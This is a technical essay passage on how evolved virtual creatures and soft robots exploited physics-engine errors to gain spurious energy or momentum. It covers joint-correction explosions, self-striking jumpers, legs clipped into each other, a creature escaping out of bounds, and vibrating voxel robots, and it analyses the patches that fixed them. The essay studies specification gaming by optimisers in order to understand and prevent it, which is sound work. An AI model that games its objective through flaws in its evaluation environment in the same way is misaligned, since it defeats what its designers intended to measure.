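new *d* = (1 − β)*d* + *he*

If *e* is constant, the gap settles at *he*/β. With *e* = 0.1 metres per second, *h* = 0.05 seconds and β = 0.2, the gap is 2.5 centimetres. But a larger gap requires larger correcting impulses, which can leave larger errors at the neighbouring joints. If *e* grows in proportion to the gap, with *e* = *qd*, the gap grows at every step when *hq* is greater than β. The corrections then open the joints faster than they close them, and the creature flies apart.

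Stopping the solver early does much more harm when the masses are unequal. If the middle part in the row of three is instead a 10-gram link, and the first part again moves away at 1 metre per second, each pass removes only 2 per cent of the leftover speed. After 20 passes the first joint is still separating at 0.67 metres per second, which opens a gap of more than 3 centimetres in a step of 0.05 seconds. ODE's documentation gives a whip as an example of a body whose joints have this problem. A solver can do better by starting from the previous step's impulses, which is called warm starting. Rapier leaves it off by default for impulse joints, although according to its documentation it noticeably improves convergence for stiff joint assemblies.

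Closed loops cause a different problem because some of their constraints are redundant. Four separate bars can move in 24 independent ways, and four hinges with five constraint rows each appear to leave four. If the hinges are parallel, the linkage can actually move in seven ways, six as a whole and one by folding, so three of the 20 rows are redundant. When small errors make the redundant rows inconsistent, no set of velocities can satisfy them all. ODE's documentation warns that redundant constraints work against each other, and that a body caught between them may fly around "with complete disregard for gravity". It describes loops as inevitable in legged creatures, since two feet on the ground form a loop with it. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes a softer approach, which tolerates small violations in exchange for stability with long time steps.

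A strong joint motor can open a large gap at the joint in a single time step. Suppose a muscle applies 1 newton-metre to a 100-gram flap, 20 centimetres long, that starts at rest on a heavy trunk. After one step of 0.05 seconds, the flap is turning at 37.5 radians per second. An engine that uses this new velocity for the whole step rotates the flap by 107 degrees but moves its centre in a straight line, so the attached end of the flap lands about 16 centimetres from the hinge.

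Limits on muscle force reduce this danger. Miconi and Channon's *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution* describes a later replication of Sims's work in which each motor drives its joint toward a set speed without exceeding a fixed maximum torque. But a torque limit that suits a large limb can still be too high for a small flap.

### The MathEngine creatures

Taylor and Massey evolved creatures whose forces and velocities were too great for their physics engine to resolve. Both then worked for MathEngine, the company that made the engine. The version they used, SDK 1.1, stored each part separately and held the joints together with multipliers and Baumgarte stabilization.

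They limited each creature to between 4 and 10 parts, depending on the run, and usually allowed 5 to 8 controller components in each part. The parts were cylinders with rounded ends, which simplified collision detection. The muscles differed from those of Sims, whose controllers set a force. In the new system, the controller set a target orientation for a ball-and-socket joint, and the muscle applied a torque to turn the joint towards it. Useful movements evolved much faster with these muscles. But these muscles pull harder the further the joint is from its target, so a sudden change of target can produce a large torque.

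With a population of 300, the best 60 creatures passed unchanged into the next generation, and 240 new ones replaced the rest. To choose a parent, the program compared two creatures and took the fitter one 90 per cent of the time. It made 40 per cent of the new creatures by copying one parent, 30 per cent by combining the descriptions of two parents through crossover, and 30 per cent by grafting. It then mutated each new creature twice on average. A run of 50 to 100 generations therefore tried roughly 12,000 to 24,000 designs. Each trial lasted 10 to 50 seconds of simulated time, with the usual time step of 0.05 seconds.

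The two researchers tried several ways of limiting the forces at the joints, but some creatures still overwhelmed the engine. Numerical errors accumulated until the constraint solver failed to find a solution. The integrator then produced incorrect velocities, and the creatures' parts seemed to blow apart in random directions. The researchers said these creatures had "exploded", and the engine could not put them back together.

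They dealt with the problem by stopping trials. Some of their rules saved computing time on poor performers, and others protected the results from failures of the engine:

| Time of check | Reason for rejecting a creature |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | No controller connection reaches a muscle |
| After one third | The creature has not moved at all |
| After one half | It has covered less than a fifth of the full-trial distance of the least fit of the previous generation's best 60 |
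| Throughout | The engine has issued more than a set number of warnings about it |
| Throughout | High velocities or other signs show that it has exploded |

An exploding creature could easily pass the first three checks, since it moves a great deal. The tally of warnings could catch a creature that repeatedly came close to failure without exploding. Neither stability check would detect a small gap that opened and closed without triggering a warning, though it would still add energy. Taylor and Massey give neither the warning threshold nor the number of trials they stopped, so the frequency of explosions is unknown.

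A shorter time step would have made the simulation more stable but slowed each run. The researchers found an early release of the next MathEngine version much more stable, but their later experience with it and a rival engine, Havok, suggested that every engine had weaknesses in some situations. They expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need similar checks.

Many of the successful swimmers were snake-like. Others pushed against the water with appendages or moved like a corkscrew, and some creatures on land crawled with their whole bodies. Taylor and Massey do not report that any of these gaits depended on joint errors. Miconi and Channon later judged by eye that the results did not compare favourably with those of Sims, though they acknowledged that this judgement was partly subjective. This gives no sign that the creatures gained a lot of energy from physics errors, but it cannot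 rule out a small gain.

### A single burst or a steady leak

An explosion can throw a creature's parts a long way without changing the motion of its centre of mass, because joint impulses leave total momentum unchanged if the engine applies them correctly. That motion would change only if the pieces met unequal drag or some pushed off the ground.

How much an explosion is rewarded therefore depends on how the experimenter measures distance. In most runs Taylor and Massey measured the movement of the centre of mass, which gives an explosion little direct reward. They also tried measuring the distance covered by the part that moved least, to discourage creatures that merely unfolded. An explosion that sent every piece flying would score very well on that measure. Because they stopped exploded creatures immediately, their account contains no example of one that was selected for the distance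 it covered.

A steady leak would instead require the gap to open and close repeatedly, without growing, at points in the stride where the correction added energy. If the swinging 1-kilogram part gained the full 0.05 joules twice in each one-second cycle, the leak would supply 0.1 watts. Under Sims's drag rule, a body with a drag coefficient of 5 kilograms per second could cruise at 0.14 metres per second on that power, covering about 1.4 metres in ten seconds. That speed is an upper limit, because it assumes that the creature turns all the leaked energy into forward motion.

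The published cases include explosions but no steady gait powered by joint correction. The twitching swimmers gained energy steadily and the self-striking jumpers gained it in bursts, but Lehman and colleagues don't attribute either gain to the joints.

*Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* describes the closest thing to a steady cycle, a creature called Ladder13. Thomas Ray, a zoologist, bred it in his own version of Sims's system, which he built on MathEngine, and chose the parents of each generation by eye. Ladder13's ancestor had six flat panels in a row with six bars on each side, and hardly moved. Ray selected its descendants for motion until one exploded. Because the explosion was more motion than any earlier creature in the line had shown, he bred from that creature and then chose offspring that lasted longer before exploding.

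In the creature Ray eventually kept, the panels begin to shake and the chain turns inside out, with the panels sliding through each other. The parts scatter and whirl around. Then the panels may shake again, and the parts return to their places before the cycle starts over. Two of his other creatures, Magnets02 and LittleArmShakey, behave similarly but eventually explode and don't come back together.

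Ray wrote that breeding had completely eliminated the explosion from Ladder13. But Ray's *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets Video* shows the creature twice under the heading "Exploding, or Not", and the first clip, one second long, is marked "fast explode". Breeding evidently removed the explosion less reliably than the article suggests.

Some of Ray's creatures also built up unnatural amounts of linear or angular momentum, which he attributed to the simulated water. He usually ran the system without collision detection, so several blocks could occupy the same space while each still experienced full drag. A fast swimmer in his system would therefore not be good evidence of an energy error at the joints. Ray reports neither an energy measurement nor a distance travelled for Ladder13.

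## Collision response and the creatures that struck themselves

When Sims evolved creatures for jumping, some left the ground by hitting themselves. According to Lehman and colleagues, a creature that brought the corners of two body parts together in a certain way triggered an error that threw it into the air. This error was in the collision detection and response code, so it was separate from the integration error that the twitching swimmers exploited.

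The account is first-hand, but it appeared 24 years after the work it describes and gives no jump height, time step or contact stiffness. Sims evolved the creatures' bodies and controllers together. In 1994 he wrote only that a number of simple jumpers had emerged, and that they used fewer different strategies than the swimmers and walkers.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles gives a similar account in *The Power of Simulation*. In some of Sims's runs, she writes, creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. She attributes this to a bug in how the simulated world defined conservation of momentum. The bodies must have evolved here too, since the creatures used the paddles to move. But Hayles gives no source for the claim, and in the remark she quotes next, Sims warns of "energy leaks from non-conservation" without mentioning paddles. She also does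 not say whether the creatures lived on land or in water. She may have known of a separate case, or she may be describing the jumpers in other words.

In both accounts a creature hits itself and then moves as a whole. Forces between its parts cannot change its total momentum, so it needs a source of momentum as well as a source of energy.

### Penalty forces and impulses

A contact resembles a joint that can push but not pull. The engine must stop two parts from moving further into each other but let them separate freely.

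The simplest penalty force is *F* = *kd*, where *d* is the penetration depth and *k* is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. If a part of mass *m* arrives at speed *v*, it sinks in to a depth of *v*/ω, where ω = √(*k*/*m*), and leaves after half an oscillation, which takes a time π/ω. With *k* = 10,000 newtons per metre and *m* = 1 kilogram, ω is 100 radians per second. A part arriving at 1 metre per second then sinks in by 1 centimetre and stays in contact for 31 milliseconds.

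The size of an impulse depends on the coefficient of restitution *e*, which is 0 if the parts stop dead against each other and 1 if they rebound at full speed. For parts that approach at speed *u*, the impulse is

*j* = (1 + *e*)*mu*

where *m* is *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) if the parts are free and do not rotate. Two 1-kilogram parts that approach at 2 metres per second have 1 joule in their relative motion. With *e* = 0.5 the impulse is 1.5 newton-seconds, and 0.25 joules remain. In a single contact without friction, an impulse of the right size never adds energy unless *e* is above 1. With friction or several contacts at once, some impulse rules can add energy.

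The right impulse is harder to calculate when the blow lands near a corner, because the part then turns as well as moving away. A uniform rod struck at one end, at right angles to its length, responds at that point as though it had a quarter of its mass. Suppose such a rod moves sideways and its end hits a fixed obstacle, with *e* = 0. An engine that ignored rotation would apply four times the proper impulse, which would stop the rod's centre but set the rod spinning with three times its original kinetic energy. There is no record of this mistake in Sims's engine, but code that handles central blows correctly could still make it when a corner is struck.

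Sims's published engine used impulses at high speeds and penalty springs at low speeds, with adjustable elasticity and friction, though Taylor and Massey describe its contacts only as the penalty method. Using both avoids a problem with each method. A spring stiff enough to stop a fast limb needs very short time steps, and an engine that supports a resting limb with impulses has to apply a new one at every step.

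Switching from an impulse to a spring can itself add energy. A fast part may already overlap another when the engine applies the impulse. If the impulse leaves the part moving slowly, the spring then pushes it out from a depth it reached without compressing any spring. For an ordinary impact this adds at most a fraction (*h*ω)² of the incoming energy, or 1 per cent with *h*ω = 0.1. Sims's engine also limited the overlap directly by shortening the previous step if a new penetration exceeded a set tolerance. It is not known whether the engine already had these features when the jumpers evolved.

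### The energy gained in a bounce

A penalty spring returns exactly the energy it absorbs only if its force follows the depth continuously. Suppose instead that the engine calculates the force at the start of each step, holds it constant until the next, and moves the part correctly under that constant force. The force then lags the depth by half a step on average, so the spring pushes too weakly while the part sinks in and too strongly while it comes out. The part therefore leaves with more energy than it had when it arrived.

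The same error occurs in devices that use motors to let a hand feel a virtual object. *Wall Chatter*, a set of university lecture slides, describes a virtual wall whose software repeatedly reads a position, calculates a force and sends it to the motor. It attributes an "energy leak" to the half-step delay caused by holding each force until the next update. According to the slides, a stiff wall needs a large *k*, which makes the wall chatter.

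The size of the gain follows from the delay. Half a step earlier, the depth was smaller by about *hv*/2, where *v* is the inward speed. The force is therefore

*F* ≈ *kd* − (*kh*/2)*v*

The last term is drag with the wrong sign. It always pushes in the direction of motion and supplies power at a rate of (*kh*/2)*v*². During the contact, *v*² averages half the square of the impact speed *v*₀, and the contact lasts π/ω. Since *k* = *m*ω², the energy gained is

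(*kh*/2) × (*v*₀²/2) × (π/ω) = (π/2)*h*ω × ½*mv*₀²

For small *h*ω, each bounce adds about (π/2)*h*ω times the incoming energy. With the 1-kilogram part, the spring of 10,000 newtons per metre and a step of 0.001 seconds, the gain is about 16 per cent. Compounding over the contact's roughly 31 steps raises it slightly, to 17 per cent. Bounce height is proportional to energy, so it doubles in five bounces.

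The percentage gain does not depend on impact speed, so it stays the same as the bounces grow. A ball with no muscles, dropped from 10 centimetres, would be bouncing more than a metre high by the end of a ten-second trial.

| Stiffness *k* (N/m) | Step *h* (s) | Deepest overlap at 1 m/s | Energy gained per bounce, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.2 cm | 5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 cm | 16 per cent |
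| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 cm | 1.6 per cent |
| 40,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 cm | 31 per cent |

All four rows are for a mass of 1 kilogram. At a given speed and step length, halving the overlap doubles the gain, so stiffening the contacts to make them look more solid also makes them add more energy.

Small parts gain more energy, as they did in the swimmers. A 100-gram part on the 10,000-newton spring gains roughly 60 per cent per bounce at the same time step, although *h*ω is then too large for the simple formula to be accurate. Two free 1-kilogram limbs that collide have an effective mass of half a kilogram in the formula, so each collision adds about 22 per cent to the energy of their relative motion.

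The energy gain also depends on how the engine moves the part during the step. Explicit Euler doubles the gain to about π*h*ω, while semi-implicit Euler nearly removes it. With semi-implicit Euler and *h*ω = 0.1, a bounce gains or loses at most about 0.25 per cent, depending on where the surface falls between two steps.

Energy losses in the contact can hide the error. Damping of about *kh*/2, or 5 newton-seconds per metre in the main example, cancels the gain, and many engines apply more than that to make contacts look less bouncy.

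This effect alone doesn't explain Sims's jumpers well. It would occur at every springy contact, including ordinary footsteps, and would usually need several bounces to become large. An error threw the jumpers upwards only when two corners met in a particular way, which suggests a sudden fault in how the engine detected the contact or selected its response.

### Overlap that an impact cannot make

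Baumgarte correction, with its separation speed of β*d*/*h*, might seem a likely culprit. After a plain impact, however, the overlap cannot be large. The parts were still apart one step earlier, so if they approached at speed *v*, they overlap by at most *vh*. The correction speed is then at most

β × *vh*/*h* = β*v*

The step length cancels, so with β = 0.2 the correction returns at most a fifth of the incoming speed, or 4 per cent of the energy. Even with β = 1, the parts separate no faster than they approached.

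An engine could exceed this limit by adding the correction speed to the rebound speed. With *e* = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the parts could leave at 1.1 times their incoming speed, with 21 per cent more energy. An engine that uses only the larger of the two speeds avoids this.

A much larger gain requires an overlap that builds up in some way other than a plain impact. For example, a muscle might drive one limb into another at 0.1 metres per second until they overlap by 5 centimetres, with the engine responding properly only at that point. With β = 0.2 and a step of 0.01 seconds, the correction separates them at 1 metre per second, which is ten times the speed at which they came together and a hundred times the kinetic energy. The limit for a plain impact does not apply because the limbs took many steps to reach this depth.

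Several ordinary features of an engine could let this happen. For example, a muscle may be so strong that the constraint solver stops before finding a large enough contact impulse. Taylor and Massey's engine was vulnerable to this because it handled contacts with the same type of solver and the same stabilization as its joints.

The engine may also ignore some overlaps on purpose. Two blocks that share a hinge have to overlap a little when the hinge bends, and Sims allowed this. His engine clipped the smaller of two connected parts halfway back from its point of attachment when testing for collisions between them, so that it could swing freely until its far end made contact. The clipped shape has an end face and corners in the middle of the visible block. A creature could in principle swing a limb so that these hidden corners entered the neighbouring part from an unusual direction. Before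 the trial, the engine ran a short simulation to push apart any parts that overlapped at birth and discarded creatures whose overlaps persisted, but this would not have caught limbs that moved into each other later.

Collision detection can also miss an overlap. Two crossed planks can pass deep into each other without a corner of either entering the other. A program that checks only for corners inside blocks will not detect the overlap until one plank shifts and a corner enters. By then the overlap may be several centimetres deep. If it is 5 centimetres deep when first detected, a penalty spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre releases 12.5 joules.

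Corners also make it harder to choose the direction of the push. When a corner is inside a block, 1 centimetre in from the side and 5 centimetres below the top, the shortest way out is sideways, and the spring holds 0.5 joules. If a slight rotation makes the engine choose the top face instead, *d* jumps from 1 to 5 centimetres and the stored energy rises to 12.5 joules, although the muscles have supplied none of the increase. An engine that always takes the shortest way out avoids the jump, because the two depths are equal when the push changes direction.

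The jumpers reportedly needed their corners to touch in a certain way, which is consistent with either an undetected overlap or a switch of direction. The surviving accounts do not show which error Sims's code contained. Taylor and Massey's creatures were less likely to trigger either error, because they were made of cylinders with rounded ends and had no corners.

### Where the momentum comes from

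The extra 12 joules alone do not lift a creature. Suppose a creature has two 1-kilogram parts, one above the other, and the error occurs in mid-air. The parts fly apart at about 3.5 metres per second each, one up and one down, until the joint between them stops them. The creature's centre of mass continues along the same path as before.

On the ground, the lower part cannot move down, so nearly all the energy goes into the upper part, which rises at about 4.9 metres per second. When the joint goes taut, it pulls the lower part along, and half of the 12 joules is lost. The two parts then move together at about 2.45 metres per second, and the creature rises by 0.3 metres. The momentum balance is correct throughout because the ground supplied all 4.9 newton-seconds.

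A jumper that starts on the ground therefore needs only an energy error. Sims usually based the jumping score on maximum height, which also suited a single burst. He mentioned average height over the trial as an alternative. The jump in this example reaches 0.3 metres but averages about 1 centimetre over ten seconds, so a creature scored on average height would have to repeat the jump many times to do well.

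If the engine failed to conserve momentum, the paddle creatures, as Hayles describes them, could have gained speed each time they struck themselves, without pushing on anything outside their bodies.

A physics engine can let a creature propel itself by hitting its own body if the engine treats the struck part as immovable ground. Suppose a 200-gram paddle hits the creature's 1.8-kilogram trunk at 2 metres per second and rebounds at the same speed. A correct engine gives the trunk an equal and opposite impulse. If the engine changes only the paddle's velocity, the creature's total momentum changes by 0.8 newton-seconds, and its centre of mass gains 0.4 metres per second in the direction of the rebound. The muscle can then swing the paddle back for another blow without undoing this gain.

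In water, where drag limits the speed, one such blow per second would provide an average thrust of 0.8 newtons, enough for a body with a drag coefficient of 5 kilograms per second to cruise at about 0.16 metres per second. A creature could also learn to time its blows, since Sims's contact sensors responded to self-contact just as they did to contact with the ground. Nothing shows that his collision response also treated the two kinds of contact alike.

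Position correction can move a creature's centre of mass without changing its momentum. If the paddle and trunk overlap by 1 centimetre, the engine should move the paddle by 9 millimetres and the trunk by 1 millimetre, in inverse proportion to their masses. An engine that moves each by 5 millimetres shifts the centre of mass by 4 millimetres. Ten such corrections a second, all in the same direction, would move the creature at 4 centimetres per second. Its velocities could all be correct, so the error would not show up in a check on *P* = Σ*mv*, only in a comparison of the distance travelled with the momentum.

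Hayles's wording is the only evidence that Sims's engine leaked momentum. A paddle swimmer could move forward without a leak, because an energy error could throw its parts against the water, which would push back. As with a fast flap, the outward and return movements would have to differ for the creature to make progress. If the paddle creatures lived on land, the ground could have supplied the momentum.

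Walls can also supply energy. Lehman and colleagues describe robots in the video game *NERO* that evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls. The wiggle worked because of a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. The robots were supposed to learn to go around the walls, and did so after the developers fixed the bug. An upward force from the wall, like the friction that supports a real climber, is enough to explain the climb, but Lehman and colleagues don't describe how the bug affected the contact forces.

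### Overlapping legs and a creature out of bounds

Two later cases, both from amateur videos, appear in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a spreadsheet of behaviours that satisfy the stated goal but not the intended one. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna collected the examples from several lists and introduced the spreadsheet in *Specification gaming examples in AI*.

The 2019 entry describes walking creatures by Code Bullet, who makes programming videos. In the Box2D engine, according to the entry, they clipped one leg into another and slid along the ground on "phantom forces" instead of walking. The entry links to a point about eight minutes into the video *AI Learns To Walk* and credits another person with reporting the case. Its title calls the creatures evolved, but the entry does not specify whether their bodies changed or only their controllers.

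The ground is the most likely source of momentum here. When two legs overlap, the physics engine pushes them apart, while the muscles can keep pressing them together. This produces repeated pushes that the muscles only partly power. If the pushes also change how hard each foot presses on the floor, friction holds one foot while the other slips, so the creature could creep forwards with hardly any visible step. Such a gait would require an error in energy conservation but not in momentum conservation. This is an inference from how contacts work, since the entry reports no measurement of the forces.

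Some engines correct overlaps by moving the parts directly, without changing their velocities, but the correction can still do work. Raising a 1-kilogram leg by 1 millimetre adds about 0.01 joules of gravitational energy. At 60 corrections a second, that would be 0.6 watts, provided the leg sank back between corrections. The soft robots that vibrated across a floor gained energy from a similar repeated correction, but their overlap was with the ground.

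The other entry, from 2015, describes a genetic algorithm meant to make a creature stick to a ceiling for as long as possible. The algorithm scored the creature by its average height during the run. The creature used a bug in the physics engine to snap out of bounds instead of holding on to the ceiling. The entry credits Jesús Higueras as both the maker of the video and the source of the report, so it is closer to a first-hand account than the entry on the walker. It does not name the engine or say whether the creature's body evolved.

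A creature can leave a closed room if collision response pushes it out on the wrong side of the wall. If the ceiling is 10 centimetres thick and the engine always pushes overlapping parts out by the shortest route, a small part that gets more than 5 centimetres into the ceiling comes out at the top. With 60 steps a second, a part moving upwards at more than 3 metres per second can reach that depth in one step. A slower creature might reach it by pressing against the ceiling with a muscle that the contact cannot resist. Once outside, the creature may land on top of the ceiling or, if the engine has pushed it out fast enough, keep rising for a while.

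This would give the creature gravitational energy that its muscles had not supplied. But the escape would raise its score even without an energy error, because a part that passed through the ceiling under its own speed would also gain height, and the score counted height on either side of the ceiling. The case therefore shows that a creature scored well through a collision error, but not whether it gained any spurious energy.

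## Time steps set by body size and the soft robots that vibrated

Sims's published engine shortened its time step when a creature's motion produced large estimated errors. A later simulator based its time step on the number of cells in the creature's body, and creatures evolved bodies that made their own simulation less accurate.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the shapes and materials of soft robots built from small cubic cells called voxels, some of which swell and shrink like muscles. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by estimating how finely it had to simulate each body. It treated bodies with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps. Selection then favoured robots with only a few cells, which received long steps. Their lowest cells could sink into the floor between steps, before the engine detected contact. The engine then pushed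 them out with an upward force, adding energy that did not come from the muscle cells. The robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground.

A soft robot's body size set the simulator's time step, and so affected how accurately the robot was simulated. The twitching swimmers gained energy through the way they moved, but a soft robot could increase the error just by losing cells, and its offspring inherited the smaller body and with it the longer step. Robots of different sizes in the same population also competed under different time steps. If a robot of six cells outran one of six hundred, part of its lead could have come from the longer step.

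### Why the step depends on the body

The robots ran in VoxCAD, a soft-body simulator that Hiller and Lipson describe in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (2012). Each cell is a point with mass and rotational inertia, and elastic beams connect it to its neighbours. A muscle cell works by changing the natural length of its beams. The engine adds up the forces on every cell, then moves all the cells at once. Hiller and Lipson call the integrator "double Euler", but their equations are those of semi-implicit Euler.

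Its stability limit, *h*ω below 2, applies to every vibration in the body. Lawlor expresses the same limit as at least π steps per cycle. A body of many cells can vibrate in many ways, and the fastest vibration sets the limit. In a straight row of cells, neighbours move in opposite directions in the fastest vibration. If *N* cells of mass *m* are joined by plain springs of stiffness *k*, its angular frequency is

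ω = 2√(*k*/*m*) × cos(π/2*N*)

The table applies this to 10-gram cells and springs with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, without damping. The last column is for a row of cells standing on end on a floor as stiff as its springs. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Cells in the row | Fastest vibration in the air (rad/s) | Longest stable step in the air (ms) | Longest stable step on the floor (ms) |
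|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,414 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1,732 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1,902 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1,975 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Setting the time step by the number of cells therefore has a slight physical basis. A simulation of two cells can use steps 41 per cent longer than a simulation of a hundred, but nearly all of that advantage is gone by ten cells. A rule that lengthened the step much more than this for small bodies would make their simulation less accurate and, if the step were long enough, unstable.

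Such a rule also ignores the floor, which acts as an extra spring under the lowest cell. The extra spring hardly affects a row of ten cells, but it shortens the longest stable step of a two-cell robot by about an eighth. With a step of 1.3 milliseconds, the two-cell robot would be stable in the air and unstable on the ground. It could shake itself off the floor, fall back and start shaking again. Lehman and colleagues attribute the vibration to undetected penetration and do not mention instability from floor contact as a possible cause.

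ArtiSynth's documentation gives an equivalent limit on the time step for deformable bodies, which is the time a disturbance takes to cross the smallest element. In the example, a disturbance crosses one cell in 1 millisecond, which is the limit for a long row. Otsubo, O'Sullivan and Shire similarly derive the longest stable step for simulations of granular material from the system's highest vibration frequency.

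### The published rule for the step

Hiller and Lipson's rule for VoxCAD does not count cells. It requires

*h* < 1/(2πω)

where ω is the highest value of √(*k*/*m*) for any bond between two cells, and *m* is the mass of the lighter one. This keeps *h*ω for a single bond below about 0.16, or roughly 39 steps per oscillation. A body of ten cells and a body of a thousand get the same step if they are made of the same materials.

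The resulting steps can be very short. *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019), which used the same engine, simulated cells 1 centimetre across with a Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, of 10 million pascals. Each bond then has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre. If a cell has the density of natural rubber and weighs 1.5 grams, the rule gives a step of about 0.02 milliseconds, or more than 50,000 steps per simulated second. Hiller and Lipson's desktop computer updated about 500,000 cells per second, so it would have needed more than 100 seconds to simulate one second of a thousand-cell body. An experimenter testing thousands of robots had good reason to use longer steps wherever a body seemed to allow them.

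The published rule does not match the anecdote, and no source explains the difference. *Simulating the Evolution of Soft and Rigid-Body Robots* (Kriegman, Cappelle and colleagues, 2017) describes a Python package that included multiple versions of the engine, because different research projects had modified the code. The version that the robots exploited may have had its own rule.

The published rule did not guarantee stability in every later version. gpuvoxels' *VXA Tags*, a guide to settings for a version that runs on graphics processors, explains that some simulations "exploded" at the recommended step, so users can choose a fraction of it, such as one half. Damping may contribute to the problem. If the engine calculates damping from the old velocity, critical damping (just enough to stop a spring from oscillating) lowers the limit on *h*ω for a single oscillator from 2 to about 0.83.

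Under the published rule, a body still affects its own time step through its materials. Making every cell a hundred times softer lengthens the step tenfold. This alone does not make floor contact less accurate, because VoxCAD makes the floor only as stiff as the cell touching it, although Hiller and Lipson accepted that cells would therefore sometimes sink in significantly. For a body of one material, *h*ω at the floor is also about 0.16. If the floor spring is as stiff as a bond, semi-implicit Euler then changes a cell's energy by less than 1 per cent per bounce. The robots' vibration probably required longer steps than this rule allows, or a different contact model.

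A robot with one hard foot could get round the published rule. VoxCAD calculates the stiffness of a bond between two different materials as

*E* = 2*E*₁*E*₂/(*E*₁ + *E*₂)

which is never more than twice the softer value. A soft body with a single hard cell at the bottom therefore has only soft bonds and receives a long step, but the floor under that cell is hard. If the foot is a hundred times stiffer than the rest, *h*ω at the floor rises to about 1.1. Without damping, and ignoring the foot's bonds, one bounce could then add up to 44 per cent to the foot's energy. No published account describes a robot that did this.

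### Into the floor between two steps

A cell that hits the floor at speed *v* can be up to *vh* deep when the engine first detects it, so the penalty spring holds up to

½*k*(*vh*)²

No force has yet slowed the cell, so this spring energy is extra. It grows with the square of the time step. For example, if a cell moves at 1 metre per second into a floor with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, it can sink 1 millimetre in a 1-millisecond step and gain 5 millijoules of spring energy. In a 2-millisecond step, it can sink 2 millimetres and gain 20 millijoules.

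The steps that follow determine how much of this energy the cell keeps. Suppose the cell weighs 10 grams, so it arrives with 5 millijoules of kinetic energy, and ignore its bonds and any damping. With semi-implicit Euler and a step of 1 millisecond, the errors on the way in and out happen to cancel, and the cell leaves as fast as it arrived.

With a step of 2 milliseconds, they no longer cancel. When the cell is 2 millimetres deep, the floor pushes it with 20 newtons for the whole step, which changes its velocity by 4 metres per second. The cell leaves upwards at 3 metres per second with 45 millijoules, nine times its original energy. It clears the floor a third of the way through the step, but the engine keeps applying the full force until the step ends, so the cell gains more energy than the spring held.

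A cell that ends its first step at a different depth gains less energy and may lose some. Averaged over all possible depths, though, it leaves with about 3.4 times the energy it had on arrival, so a robot under these conditions would not need to time its landings to gain energy.

A kick this strong requires a floor stiffer than the robot's bonds. If the bonds also had a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a body of these cells would be unstable at a time step of 2 milliseconds even in the air. In a whole body, the lowest cell would share its energy with the cells above. Lehman and colleagues give no step length, stiffness or number of cells, so the size of the kick in the actual simulator is unknown.

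An upward kick makes a robot bounce, but its sideways momentum has to come from friction. In VoxCAD's published friction model, a cell stays in place until the sideways force on it exceeds a set fraction of the force pressing it into the floor, then slides against a smaller resistance. Friction can therefore be strong during a kick, and there is none while the cell is in the air. A lopsided robot could push backwards against the floor during the kick and bring the cell forwards while it is in the air. This would explain the drift without the simulator failing to conserve momentum, although Lehman and colleagues do not describe how the vibration became forward motion.

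### Three patches

Lehman and colleagues list three changes that made the results more realistic. Each affects a different step in how a small body led to the drift.

The team raised the minimum size of a creature, which prevented robots from shedding cells to get the longest time steps. Step length still depended on body size, so the smallest permitted body still received the longest step.

They also adjusted the calculation of the step to reduce ground penetration. Halving the step halves the greatest undetected depth and quarters the energy in the spring, so a small body no longer led to a deep overlap. Lehman and colleagues do not give the new formula. Itasca's *Timestep Determination*, from the manual for a particle simulator, describes one possible method. In addition to the stability limit, that program limits how far any piece may move in one step. If the allowed distance is half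 a millimetre, a cell falling at 1 metre per second gets a step of at most about half a millisecond, however few cells its body has.

The remaining change was to increase damping at ground contact, which allowed the overlap but removed energy before the robot could use it to vibrate. Hiller and Lipson's engine already had an adjustable damping ratio for collisions, from zero to critical damping. Damping at the floor does not stop all bouncing, because the bonds inside the body also store energy. According to gpuvoxels' guide, the floor damping setting alone determines the bounce only for a single-voxel robot.

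### The 2013 study and its Jitter gait

*Unshackling Evolution*, the soft-robot study that Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues published in 2013, does not mention the exploit. The team evolved robots in VoxCAD, normally on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of cells. They ran each experimental treatment 35 times, with a population of 30 for 1,000 generations, which is up to about a million trials per treatment.

The genotype was a small network of mathematical functions that took a cell's coordinates and returned either a material or an empty space. Robots could usually use four materials: two kinds of muscle that swelled and shrank in opposite phase at a fixed rhythm, a soft passive tissue and a stiff one. The score was the distance the centre of mass moved between the start and end of ten muscle cycles.

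One treatment rewarded distance alone, while three others each added a penalty, for cells, for muscle cells or for connections between cells. The penalty for cells multiplied the distance by one minus the fraction of the grid that the robot filled, so a robot of 400 cells kept 60 per cent of its score and one of eight cells kept 99.2 per cent. This would favour small bodies even in a physics engine without errors, so a small robot from this treatment is not in itself evidence of an exploit.

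Cheney and colleagues sorted the evolved gaits into types, and one type, called Jitter, sounds like the vibrating robots. It evolved only in runs with a penalty. But they describe a Jitter robot as a long body that moves by bouncing its often large back section up and down, while the vibrating robots of the anecdote had only a few cells. Nothing in the 2013 study connects Jitter with floor penetration or long time steps. The team archived every evolved robot along with the code and settings, so someone could test the Jitter robots directly.

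Vibration is common among evolved soft robots in general. For *Biodiversity in Evolved Voxel-based Soft Robots* (2021), Medvet, Bartoli and colleagues labelled by eye 5,200 simulations from a different, two-dimensional simulator. In 992 of them, the robot vibrated so fast that it was hard to tell which parts were touching the ground. The researchers treated vibration as an ordinary way of moving and did not attribute it to errors in the physics.

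### The same step for every body

Evolution Gym, a two-dimensional simulator and set of tasks for evolving soft robots, avoids the link between body size and accuracy. It runs 1,500 steps per second for every body, so a robot that loses cells does not get a longer time step. Each command from the controller lasts 30 steps (Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues, *Evolution Gym*, 2021).

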